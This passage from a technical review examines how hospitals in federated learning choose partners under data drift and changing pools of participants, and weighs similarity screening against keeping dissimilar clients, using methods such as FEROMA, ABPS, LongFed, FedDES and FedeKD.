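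The closest test is of FEROMA, a method that Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*. In each round, every client runs an encoder on a sample of its data and sends the server a noisy statistical summary of the results. The server measures the distance D between each client's new summary and each summary from the previous round. It then starts the client from an average of the previous round's models, weighted in proportion to exp(−D). A client that had no influence on the host in one round can therefore have a large influence in the next.

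Li and colleagues changed the clients' data every four rounds, every two rounds or every round. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. "Best rival" is the most accurate of the ten other methods they ran, including FedAvg.

| Images | FedAvg | Best rival | FEROMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 71.8 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 33.0 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
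| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 59.1 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Office objects (Office-Home) | 41.0 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

FEROMA led by more than ten points on the two collections with artificial shifts. On the X-rays and office objects, where the data kept its natural differences, it was at most 0.3 points ahead of FedDrift, an earlier method for grouping clients under drift. But FedDrift needs much more computation, and Li and colleagues could not run it with 50 or more clients. FEROMA took about as long as FedAvg, and its summaries were at most 0.35% of the size of the model.

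The drift may also have favoured the method. On the digits with the strongest shifts, FEROMA stayed at about 90% whether the data changed 5, 10 or 20 times in 20 rounds. One would expect this if clients mostly moved between kinds of data that another client had just trained on, because a suitable model would already be available. A hospital whose patients change in a new way might have no suitable model available. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not keep models for kinds of data absent from the final round.

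FEROMA also does not spare any client the work of taking part, since every client trains and sends its model. It shows that embedding comparisons can track changing data, but not how long a decision to exclude a hospital remains sound.

Seidi and colleagues' method, ABPS, deals more directly with rejected partners that have become useful. Each hospital unit measures how much its current partners improve its own validation score, and ranks possible partners by their average benefit so far. It adds a bonus for partners it has rarely tried, and one time in ten it moves a random candidate to the top of the list. A unit can therefore discover that it was wrong about a partner, or that the partner has changed.

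An optional filter limits this by comparing units on a few summary figures, such as their death rates and numbers of patients, and keeping the most similar quarter. The random choices come only from candidates that pass, so a unit never tries the others unless their figures change.

The published algorithm also gives old and new observations equal weight. If a partner was harmful in 40 joint rounds and then becomes equally helpful, its average benefit will take about 40 more joint rounds to return to zero. Seidi and colleagues write that old evidence should count for less after a large drift, but their algorithm has no step that does this.

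The main ABPS experiment does not test drift either. It used 230 small "centres", made by dividing MIMIC-IV by care unit and two-year period. The paper acknowledges that these periods do not correspond to calendar time, because the database shifts each patient's dates by a random number of years. The full version of ABPS matched the best federated method, with an AUROC of 0.758, while sending 9% as much data as FedAvg.

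They also made 40 larger centres using the true periods of admission. With these centres, FedAvg reached 0.813 and ABPS at most 0.793. The differences between periods were evidently too small to make averaging everyone's models a poor choice. But centres from all periods trained at the same time, so this result does not show what happens to a choice of partners as the years pass.

### When the host retrains its encoder

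A host whose patients have changed will eventually want to retrain its model, and this makes the stored averages useless because neural networks have no fixed order for the numbers in an embedding. Suppose the host and a candidate have identical patients, and both have an average of (0.8, 0.1). If the retrained encoder represents the same information in the opposite order, the host's average becomes (0.1, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the candidate's stored average then falls from 1 to 0.25, although no patient has changed.

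The host therefore has to send the new weights to every candidate, including those it rejected, and collect new averages. It could instead keep the old encoder just for scoring, but that encoder may represent new kinds of patient poorly. Li and colleagues describe a similar weakness in FEROMA, whose summaries depend on a model trained for only a few rounds. If that model is too simple or has not learned enough, the distances between summaries mean little.

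A host can separate the two causes by running the new encoder on data from both its old and recent patients and comparing the averages. Any difference comes from the patients, since the encoder is the same. Scores based on class proportions or other summary figures avoid the problem because they don't use an encoder.

### When candidates join or leave

EHRFL compares the host with one candidate at a time, so adding a candidate does not change the others' scores, but it can change who should take part. If the host keeps the five most similar candidates, a new one may replace the fifth. A partner also becomes less valuable when another partner with nearly the same data joins.

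In other methods, a client's score depends on who else is in the pool. FEROMA divides each weight by the sum of all the weights and can discard clients whose weight falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the pool consists of five clients that all match the host perfectly. Each gets a weight of 0.2 and passes. If ten more perfect matches and five very different clients join, each of the 15 matches gets a weight of less than 0.07 and fails. FEROMA then averages all the clients' models, including those of the five unsuitable clients.

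Grouping methods face a similar problem, since new clients may need a group that does not yet exist. *FedDAA* notes that earlier grouping methods do not adjust the number of groups over time. *FedDAG* searches again for the best grouping after a set number of new clients join.

The pool of candidates has the greatest effect when a score measures how far a client is from all the others combined. Suppose five clients have an average of 0 on some scale and a sixth has an average of 1. The sixth client's distance from the rest is 1, and each of the other five has a distance of 0.2. If ten clients with an average of 1 then join, the sixth client's distance falls to 0.33 and that of the original five rises to 0.73. The sixth client is now closer to the rest than the original five are, although the data of all six is unchanged.

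### From six clients to twenty

Kabgere and SS encountered this problem in the closest existing test of whether a divergence score still works in a larger federation. Their clients held networks of linked items instead of patient records, and their scores were statistics of those networks, not embeddings. Three clients had real citation networks of scientific papers, and three had artificial networks.

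They calculated two scores for each client before training. Degree divergence compares the link counts of the items in a client's network with those in all the other clients' networks combined. Spectral divergence makes the same comparison using the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that records which items are linked. These eigenvalues summarise the network's overall shape. They then correlated each score with the harm to each client, compared with training alone.

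They later added 14 artificial clients, recalculated the scores and trained everything again. The table gives the correlations between each score and harm.

| Clients | Training method | Degree divergence | Spectral divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | FedProx | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6 | FedAvg | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 20 | FedProx | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 20 | FedAvg | 0.53 | −0.05 |

With FedProx, spectral divergence was an almost perfect predictor with six clients (correlation 0.97) but nearly useless with twenty (0.15). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95% confidence interval for six clients starts at about 0.75 and the one for twenty ends at about 0.56. The drop in degree divergence's correlation, from 0.90 to 0.49, is less certain because the six-client interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.99, which includes 0.49.

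The original clients' spectral scores show what happened:

| Original client | Score among 6 clients | Score among 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, dense A | 0.391 | 0.296 |
| Artificial, dense B | 0.328 | 0.226 |
| Artificial, less dense | 0.247 | 0.140 |
| Citations, CiteSeer | 0.281 | 0.294 |
| Citations, PubMed | 0.271 | 0.285 |
| Citations, Cora | 0.263 | 0.277 |

The new clients resembled the artificial ones, whose scores fell by about 0.1, while the citation networks' scores hardly changed. Dense B, which had lost more than half its achievable accuracy in the small federation, dropped from second most divergent of the six to fifth. A host that used the score as a warning would have flagged Dense B in the small pool but overlooked it in the large one.

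Kabgere and SS conclude that spectral divergence had mostly been separating artificial networks from real ones, a distinction that happened to coincide with harm. Their explanation fits the two dense artificial networks, but the third artificial network had the lowest score of the six networks. The new clients also changed the shared model, so the harm to each client may have changed along with its score.

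Repeating the analysis on the 17 artificial clients alone removed the contrast between real and artificial networks. Degree divergence still correlated with harm, at 0.56 under FedAvg and 0.51 under FedProx. The correlation for spectral divergence was only 0.26 under FedAvg but 0.50 under FedProx, almost the same as for degree divergence. The evidence that degree divergence is sound and spectral divergence is not therefore depends on the training method.

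Even the remaining correlation is fragile. Across all 20 clients, the rank correlation between degree divergence and harm was only 0.26 to 0.33 and not significant, so a few extreme clients may account for much of the result. Kabgere and SS also ran more than twenty tests without correcting for multiple testing. With the usual correction, the p-values of 0.016 and 0.027 for degree divergence would not be significant.

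### Testing the cause and the remedy

A score can predict harm without measuring its cause. To test whether link density causes the harm, Kabgere and SS kept a network's items, their features and their classes fixed and changed only the links. They moved in six steps from an unusually dense network to one like those of the other clients. If density were the cause, the harm should have shrunk at each step. But the correlation between degree divergence and harm was only 0.07 over 120 networks of 800 items, and 0.08 over 36 networks of 3,000 items. With 120 networks, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.25, so the links alone probably explain little of the harm in this setting.

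They also tested a more specific explanation, that the unusual client's updates were too small to influence the average. The updates were smaller than the other clients' average in all 24 runs. Enlarging them raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but this could be chance (p = 0.17). The real cause may be some other property that tends to accompany an unusual number of links, such as how hard a client's classes are to tell apart. If so, the score won't work in any federation where the two don't occur together.

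They tried using the scores as a remedy, which at first seemed to work. They varied μ, the strength of the penalty in FedProx. With μ = 0.02 for every client, average accuracy was 71.8%. When they gave a stronger penalty to clients that diverged more, it rose to 76.2%, a significant gain over ten runs (p = 0.001).

However, this had also raised the average penalty to 0.68, or 34 times the original. So they ran a control with μ = 0.68 for every client. Its accuracy was 76.9%, slightly higher than with the divergence-based penalties, though the difference could be chance. The gain had come from a stronger penalty overall, and the divergence scores had added nothing.

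Leaving clients out can help for reasons unrelated to similarity, so screening needs a comparable control, such as Kim and colleagues' comparison with the average group of the same size. Rescoring would pass the same kind of test only if a host that replaces partners when their scores change did better than one that replaces as many partners, equally often, at random.

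## Reasons to keep dissimilar clients

Similarity screening suits a host that will use the model only on its own patients. A company that sells a model to many hospitals, or a health ministry that wants one for a whole country, also needs it to work at hospitals that never joined the federation. If all the participants resemble one another, the model may learn little about patients at other hospitals.

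### Choosing clients for variety

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Advocating for the Silent*, studied models for clients that took no part in training. They reason that records which are rare among the participants may be common elsewhere, so errors on rare records should count for more. In place of the ordinary average loss, they use

E[ℓ(z) · log(1/P(z))],

where ℓ(z) is the model's loss on record z and P(z) is the probability of such a record. An error on a record with a probability of 0.01 then counts 6.6 times as much as an error on one with a probability of 0.5.

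Next, they bound the gap between this loss and the training loss when only K of the participants train. Part of the bound is

(b/K) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

The sum runs over the participants that do not train, b is the largest possible loss, and H(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) is the cross entropy between client i's data and those of some other participant j. Cross entropy is lower when j's data match i's more closely. The server can therefore leave out a client that has a close counterpart, and should keep one that has none. This leads to a simple rule:

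1. The server stores the latest gradient from each client.
2. For each client, it finds the highest cosine similarity between that client's gradient and any other client's.
3. It selects the clients for which this highest similarity is lowest.

The theorem only weakly supports the rule. Its bound uses the cross entropy in place of a smaller quantity, the entropy of the omitted client's own data, which does not depend on any other client. A bound using that entropy would be tighter, and it would favour keeping clients with varied data whether or not others resemble them. Wu and colleagues say only that the bound inspired the rule, so the experiments matter more.

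They divided each of three datasets among 100 clients and let 40 take part. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies in per cent, the first on the selected clients' own test data and the second on test data that represent all 100 clients.

| Clients that train in each round | Handwriting | Small photographs | Shakespeare's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar gradients | 95.5 / 82.3 | 49.9 / 42.0 | 55.0 / 43.5 |
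| Most similar gradients | 95.3 / 59.8 | 60.9 / 32.2 | 30.2 / 22.2 |
| Random choice | 95.9 / 69.4 | 49.9 / 38.9 | 45.2 / 37.3 |
| All 40 participants | 98.7 / 80.1 | 61.4 / 41.6 | 53.7 / 43.2 |

On the photograph dataset, choosing similar clients raised scores by 11 points on the clients' own data but lowered them by 10 points on the whole population. The test on their own data may also have been easier, because similar clients shared the same few classes. On the other two datasets, choosing similar clients gave no advantage.

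Training with all 40 clients did about as well on the whole population as training with only the least similar ones. The differences, 0.3 to 2.2 points, are within the variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a narrow set of clients, but not for preferring unusual ones when the server can train with everyone. It also doesn't test screening for a host, since "similar" here means similar to any other client.

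*Diversity-Aware Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Halleryd, Sinaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the same direction. With 15% of clients training in each round, a diverse and balanced selection generalised better than biased selections.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to clients with more even class proportions. On handwriting, this raised accuracy for the whole population from 53.1% under FedAvg's weights to 74.9%. Equal weights for all clients reached 70.7%, so most of the gain came from no longer weighting clients by size. The results varied by more than ten points between runs.

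### Unusual clients or representative ones

Variety can also mean choosing a few clients that stand in for everyone. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating Full Participation*, propose a method called LongFed, which looks for the set S of clients that minimises

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²,

where gᵢ is client i's gradient and the sum runs over all clients. Each selected client's update then counts once for every client it represents. A second condition makes the server select similar clients about equally often, so that it doesn't keep picking the same representative.

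This aim and that of Wu and colleagues can lead to opposite choices. Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, have gradients of length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.9 between A and B and between B and C, 0.7 between A and C, and only 0.1 between D and each of the others. The server can train with only one hospital.

- Wu and colleagues' rule picks D, whose highest similarity is 0.1. For the others it is 0.9.
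- LongFed picks B. The squared distance between two of these gradients is 2 minus twice their similarity, so the sum is 2.2 for B, 2.6 for A or C, and 5.4 for D.

B is the better choice if the model will serve hospitals in the same proportions as these four, since three of them are alike. D is better only if the hospitals outside the federation mostly resemble D. A host screening for its own use would pick B if it were A, but would choose differently if it were D, because no candidate is close to D.

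The conflict eases when the server can pick more hospitals. With two places, LongFed picks B and D, and gives B three times D's weight. But if a fifth hospital, E, joins with exactly the same data as D, Wu and colleagues' rule ranks D and E last because they match each other perfectly. A server with two places would then leave out that kind of patient entirely. LongFed would still pick B and either D or E.

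In tests with 100 clients, of which five or ten trained per round, LongFed was nearly as accurate as training with all of them. On clothing images, it beat most earlier methods by about 20% when each client had images from only one class, and by about 8% when the data was divided less unevenly. An earlier method, divFL, also chooses representative clients but has no rule about how often it selects them. It matched LongFed in three of six uneven divisions of the data and did worse in the other three.

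Hospital federations are much smaller, which strengthens the case for representation. In *Cluster Domain-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning in The Healthcare Field (CDCSF)*, Lakrouni, Sebgui and Bah (2026) argue that leaving out even a few healthcare clients can remove a whole kind of data from training. Much like similarity screening, their method compares clients by average embeddings, but it then groups similar clients and selects from every group. Within each group, it gives priority to fast clients and those it has seldom selected. On medical data that differed between sites, it was 2% more accurate than FedAvg and 8% more accurate than Power-of-Choice.

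### Which hospitals screening leaves out

A screening rule is designed to reject unusual hospitals, but it can also reject a small hospital because privacy noise distorts its average, or a new one because it has few records to average. If each of the four hospitals in the example chose its own partners this way, the other three would rank D last. D might then have to train alone, like the small hospital in Cui and colleagues' study that no other hospital needed.

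Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that clients serving minority populations often have little data or computing power, which makes them more likely to be excluded. They reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the relevant field. Most of the papers divided standard datasets into artificial clients, so a rare image class had to represent a disadvantaged group of people.

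No study seems to have excluded hospitals for dissimilarity and then compared the results by patient group. Shen and colleagues came closest, but the patient groups they compared at two hosts were too small to support a conclusion.

*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) provides some evidence of how much a small hospital could lose by being excluded. It compares local-only models with FedProx at four sites. Accuracy was higher with FedProx by 3.8 points at Cleveland, the largest site, with 242 patients, by 9.5 points at a veterans' hospital in Long Beach with 160, and by 8.4 points at the Swiss site with 98. If the Swiss site used a fifth of its records for testing, its gain would amount to about two more correct predictions.

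In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) trained models on records from the same four sites, and the results show how unstable such figures are. The Swiss test set had 16 patients, and FedAvg's accuracy on it had a standard deviation of 11.4 points over five runs.

Malkani mainly studied a form of partial exclusion, in which some servers replace the average of the clients' updates with a median or another rule that resists outliers, to protect the model from faults and sabotage. These rules also reduced the influence of whichever honest hospital had the most atypical updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest site, in Switzerland. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, however, the rules tended to discount larger institutions.

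Losing a large hospital can make a federation's model less accurate. Under several of the outlier-resistant rules, leaving out the largest site lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points in the heart data and by 7.5 to 10.4 points in the skin data. Malkani removed these sites to separate the effect of lost data from that of an attack, so the figures don't measure the effect of removing a site because it is dissimilar. They are still a reason for a host to consider a candidate's size before rejecting it.

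### When the host has similar patients of its own

A host can reply that it is building a model for its own patients and promises nothing to anyone else. The excluded hospitals can form another federation or adapt the finished model, as the excluded clients did in Scheltjens and colleagues' later study. This reply is fair as long as the host doesn't present its model as suitable for other hospitals' patients. But the reply doesn't address the host's own minority patients, who may resemble those at a hospital it rejected.

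Suppose a host has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a rare blood disorder. A specialist hospital treats mostly people with that disorder. Its average embedding is far from the host's, so screening rejects it. Suppose also that admitting it would change the host's accuracy as follows:

| Host's patients | Number | Accuracy without the specialist hospital | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare blood disorder | 50 | 70% | 80% |
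| All others | 950 | 85% | 84% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84.25% | 83.8% |

Five more patients with the disorder would get a correct prediction, but about ten of the others would no longer get one. Judged by overall accuracy, the host is right to reject the specialist hospital, and a full leave-one-out comparison would lead to the same decision as the similarity score. The host would see the conflict only if it measured accuracy separately for the two groups, which would be difficult. If it kept a fifth of its records for testing, it would have only ten patients with the disorder, so a ten-point change in their accuracy would be a difference of one patient.

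Whether to accept this trade-off is partly an ethical judgement, since an error may do more harm in one group than in the other. But the host faces this choice only because it must use one model for everyone. Mueller and Street start from the same problem, in which another hospital's knowledge may help with a group that is rare at the host, while the host's own model remains more reliable for its usual patients.

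### Choosing among models for each patient

Their method, FedDES, leaves each client's model intact and decides case by case which ones to use.

1. Each client trains a model on its own records and sends it to all the others, once. Every client then holds the whole collection.
2. The host runs all the models on its own training records and notes which ones are right about each record.
3. For each record, it finds the training records on which the models gave the most similar predictions.
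4. It trains a small neural network to judge, from each model's performance on those similar records, how likely that model is to be right.
5. For a new patient x, this network gives each model j a weight αⱼ(x), which can be exactly zero. The prediction is Σⱼ αⱼ(x) pⱼ(x), where pⱼ(x) is model j's own prediction.

If three models estimate a patient's risk of death at 30%, 20% and 90%, and their weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the combined estimate is 26%. The third model doesn't affect this patient's estimate but may have the largest weight for the next patient.

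On intensive-care records from 50 American hospitals, FedDES reached a mean balanced accuracy of 73.1, about seven points above local-only models. The next-best method, FML, gained about two points. Giving every model the same weight gained half a point and left 53% of the hospitals worse off than with their local-only models, so the gain from FedDES came from choosing among the models.

Under FedDES, 15.3% of the hospitals, or about eight of the 50, still did more than half a point worse than they did training alone. That is about half the share under FML. Under either method, the hospitals that did worse lost about four points on average. The small hospitals' test sets contain so few deaths that many of these losses could be chance, so the true number of harmed hospitals is unknown.

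Collaboration can also improve a hospital's predictions overall while making them worse for some of its patients. When eight institutions used FedDES to detect tumours in slices of brain scans, it corrected the local model's errors on 7.7% of the slices and introduced new errors on 2.5%. Mueller and Street did not report whether the new errors fell mainly on one kind of patient, so it remains unproven that FedDES helps the minority patients it was meant to help.

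They also tested a version in which each client uses the same weights for all its records, which is closer to choosing partners once. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, these fixed weights avoided nearly as much harm as the full method: they harmed between 0% and 5.0% of clients, while the full method harmed between 0% and 3.3%. The full method, which chooses weights for each record, was two to three percentage points more accurate than fixed weights. Even when clients' classes differed most, it gave more than 70% of the weight to other clients' models, although many of those clients would have looked dissimilar.

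### Limiting what the host learns from the others

*FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) also keeps all the clients but gives each one a large private model and a small one to share. The small model learns to imitate the private one, and the server averages the small models. Each private model then trains on both its client's records and the averaged model's predictions. A trust weight limits how much it learns from each of those predictions.

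The weight depends on how much the two models disagree. If p is the private model's prediction for a record and q the averaged model's, the disagreement is

E = ½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] / [H(p) + H(q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Two confident predictions that contradict each other therefore give a high E. The method compares each record with the others in the same small batch. If Ẽ is the number of standard deviations by which E exceeds the batch average, the weight is

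w = 1/(1 + exp(Ẽ)).

A record with average disagreement gets a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.12 at two standard deviations above the average and 0.88 at two below.

Because this method's weights are relative, they stay near one half on average even if all the averaged model's predictions are misleading, so a host with unsuitable partners never ignores the federation completely. The method also equates disagreement with the host's model with unreliability. If the host's model is confidently wrong about patients with a rare disorder and the averaged model is right, the method gives the correct predictions a low weight.

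Nguyen and colleagues tested FedeKD on six artificial clients. On four image collections with very uneven classes (α = 0.1), FedAvg scored an average of 46 to 55 points below local-only training, perhaps partly because it ran for only five rounds. FedeKD stayed within 0.8 points. On the clothing images, the worst-affected client lost 2.1 points with FedeKD and 77 with FedAvg.

However, FedeKD did slightly worse than local-only training in 11 of the 12 classification tests. In six further tests on grading diabetic eye disease, it reduced the average error in five, but always by less than the variation between runs. It prevented nearly all the harm, but clients could have done about as well by training alone. Nguyen and colleagues report average and worst-case changes but not how many clients did worse, and they acknowledge not testing fairness between groups of people.

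### The cost of keeping everyone

The table compares these two methods with EHRFL's screening, for a host that is considering several candidates.

| | Screening, then federated training | FedDES | FedeKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares records | Every candidate | Every candidate | Every candidate |
| Who trains | The host and the candidates it admits | Everyone, separately | Everyone, in every round |
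| What a candidate sends | A noisy average, then a model in each round if admitted | A finished model, once | A small model in each round |
| Models the host runs for each new patient | One | All of them | One |
| Can the host ignore a candidate completely? | Yes, for all patients | Yes, for each patient separately | No |

FedDES can need less communication than screening. With 19 candidates, one host would receive 19 finished models, whereas training with five admitted partners under EHRFL's settings takes 3,000 transfers over 300 rounds, or 100 if ten rounds are enough. In Mueller and Street's test with 20 clients, FedDES sent about a sixth as much data as FML. It used about 50% more computation, but three quarters of that came from an optional step that lets each client train both its model and its selection network on all its records.

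The other considerations favour exclusion. In Kim and colleagues' cost model, keeping 19 candidates costs more than keeping five. Each of the 19 must also hand over a trained model, from which an attacker might reconstruct patient records, whereas a candidate that fails EHRFL's screening reveals only a noisy average. The host must then store all the models and run them on every patient. FedeKD requires less of the host after training, but every client must maintain two models and take part in each round.

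No study has directly compared either method with similarity screening. Bao and colleagues found that the choice of partners mattered more than the training algorithm, but their study predates both methods. Mueller and Street compared FedDES only with methods that allow each client a different type of model, which excluded most methods for choosing partners. A direct test on hospital records would give both approaches the same candidates and report results for each hospital and each sufficiently large group of patients.
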